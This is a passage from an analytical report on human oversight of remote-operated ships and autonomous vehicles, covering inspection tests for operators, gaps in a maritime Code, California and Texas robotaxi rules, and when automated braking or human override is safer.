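| Understand the system | Pause a simulated encounter and ask the operator what the ship will do next and why |
| Verify its decisions | Mix right and wrong proposals, and count how many of each the operator rejects |
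| Override it | Time how long the operator takes to gain control, including when the navigation software has frozen |
| Sort alerts by ship | Trigger alerts on several ships at once and count actions on the wrong ship |
| Reach a fallback state | Cut the connection at different points on the route and see what the ship does |
| Keep records | Choose an encounter from four weeks earlier and reconstruct it |

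The Code already calls for annual surveys of remote operations centres, and inspectors could run such tests during them. But the 30-day requirement for records is the only one of these provisions that specifies a number. An inspector who found that an operator takes 40 seconds to gain control would have no standard for judging whether that is too long. National authorities could set a limit for each route, based on how quickly danger can develop there.

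The 30-day minimum is also short if inspectors visit once a year, because a company could delete 11 months of records before each visit. Storing short extracts from every alarm and override for several years would cost much less than keeping all the video.

Under the Code, a national authority that has approved a centre's operators to control one ship may need to review that approval before the centre adds a second (paragraph 6.4.2). An inspector could repeat the tests with both ships to see how much performance drops.

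California's road rules are easier to enforce because they set time limits for answering first responders and for directing cars out of an emergency area, though neither limit covers how long a car stays in the way. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that fails to redirect its fleet in time.

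A newer California law comes closer to measuring harm. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that SB 1246 allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an autonomous vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The 30-minute limit is easy to check but generous, since even a ten-minute delay can matter a lot to someone waiting for an ambulance. Texas will require companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An inspector can easily confirm that a plan exists but needs an exercise to test whether it works.

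### Decisions that may be better without a human check

All these measures assume that a human should be able to check what the system does. The case against checking some decisions runs as follows:

1. A check helps only if a person can complete it in time and corrects more mistakes than they introduce.
2. For some decisions, people are too slow or their answers make the result worse.
3. Checking those decisions therefore adds delay or danger without improving them.

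Emergency braking is the clearest example, since even the one-second delay in Uber's software used up most of the time left before the crash in Tempe. A human check can also do harm when a car has time to wait, as the wrong answer in Austin and the backlog in San Francisco show.

Porathe asks whether automation should be able to override the officer when a ship's equipment shows that it is about to run aground, since the officer may be asleep, drunk or distracted. But automation with that power might also block a captain who had a good reason to leave the planned route.

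Supporters of human oversight reply that removing people does not make a system safe. Aarset (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the Norwegian safety researcher Stig Ole Johnsen as arguing that these systems become safer when designers understand operators' work and build the technology around it. Johnsen was introducing a book he had co-edited, so this is expert opinion, not a test result. The Viking Sky incident is better evidence, because the crew had no way to delay the generator shutdown.

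The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The Viking Sky's crew had minutes to decide and knew how close the ship was to land, which the automation did not take into account, so a person should be able to delay an engine shutdown. A remote worker has neither advantage when a pedestrian steps in front of a car, so the software should brake without waiting for a person's approval.

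The Code does not make this distinction clearly. Under paragraph 8.7.2, operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No supervisor could guarantee a risk-free takeover with another boat 20 seconds away. For such cases, a national authority would do better to require proof that the software can avoid a collision on its own.

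People can control a system without checking each of its decisions. They can decide where and in what weather it may operate, review its recordings, and withdraw it if it performs badly. Waymo's managers, for example, stopped the San Francisco service before a storm.

Companies can also make a check safer by letting one person make the craft more cautious but requiring two to agree before making it less cautious. Under that rule, a single "No" would not have been enough to send the car past the bus in Austin. If each agent wrongly answered "No" for one loading bus in 50, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for only one in 2,500. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both agents would see the same unclear images. The second check would take another agent's time and lengthen the wait slightly, but only for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.
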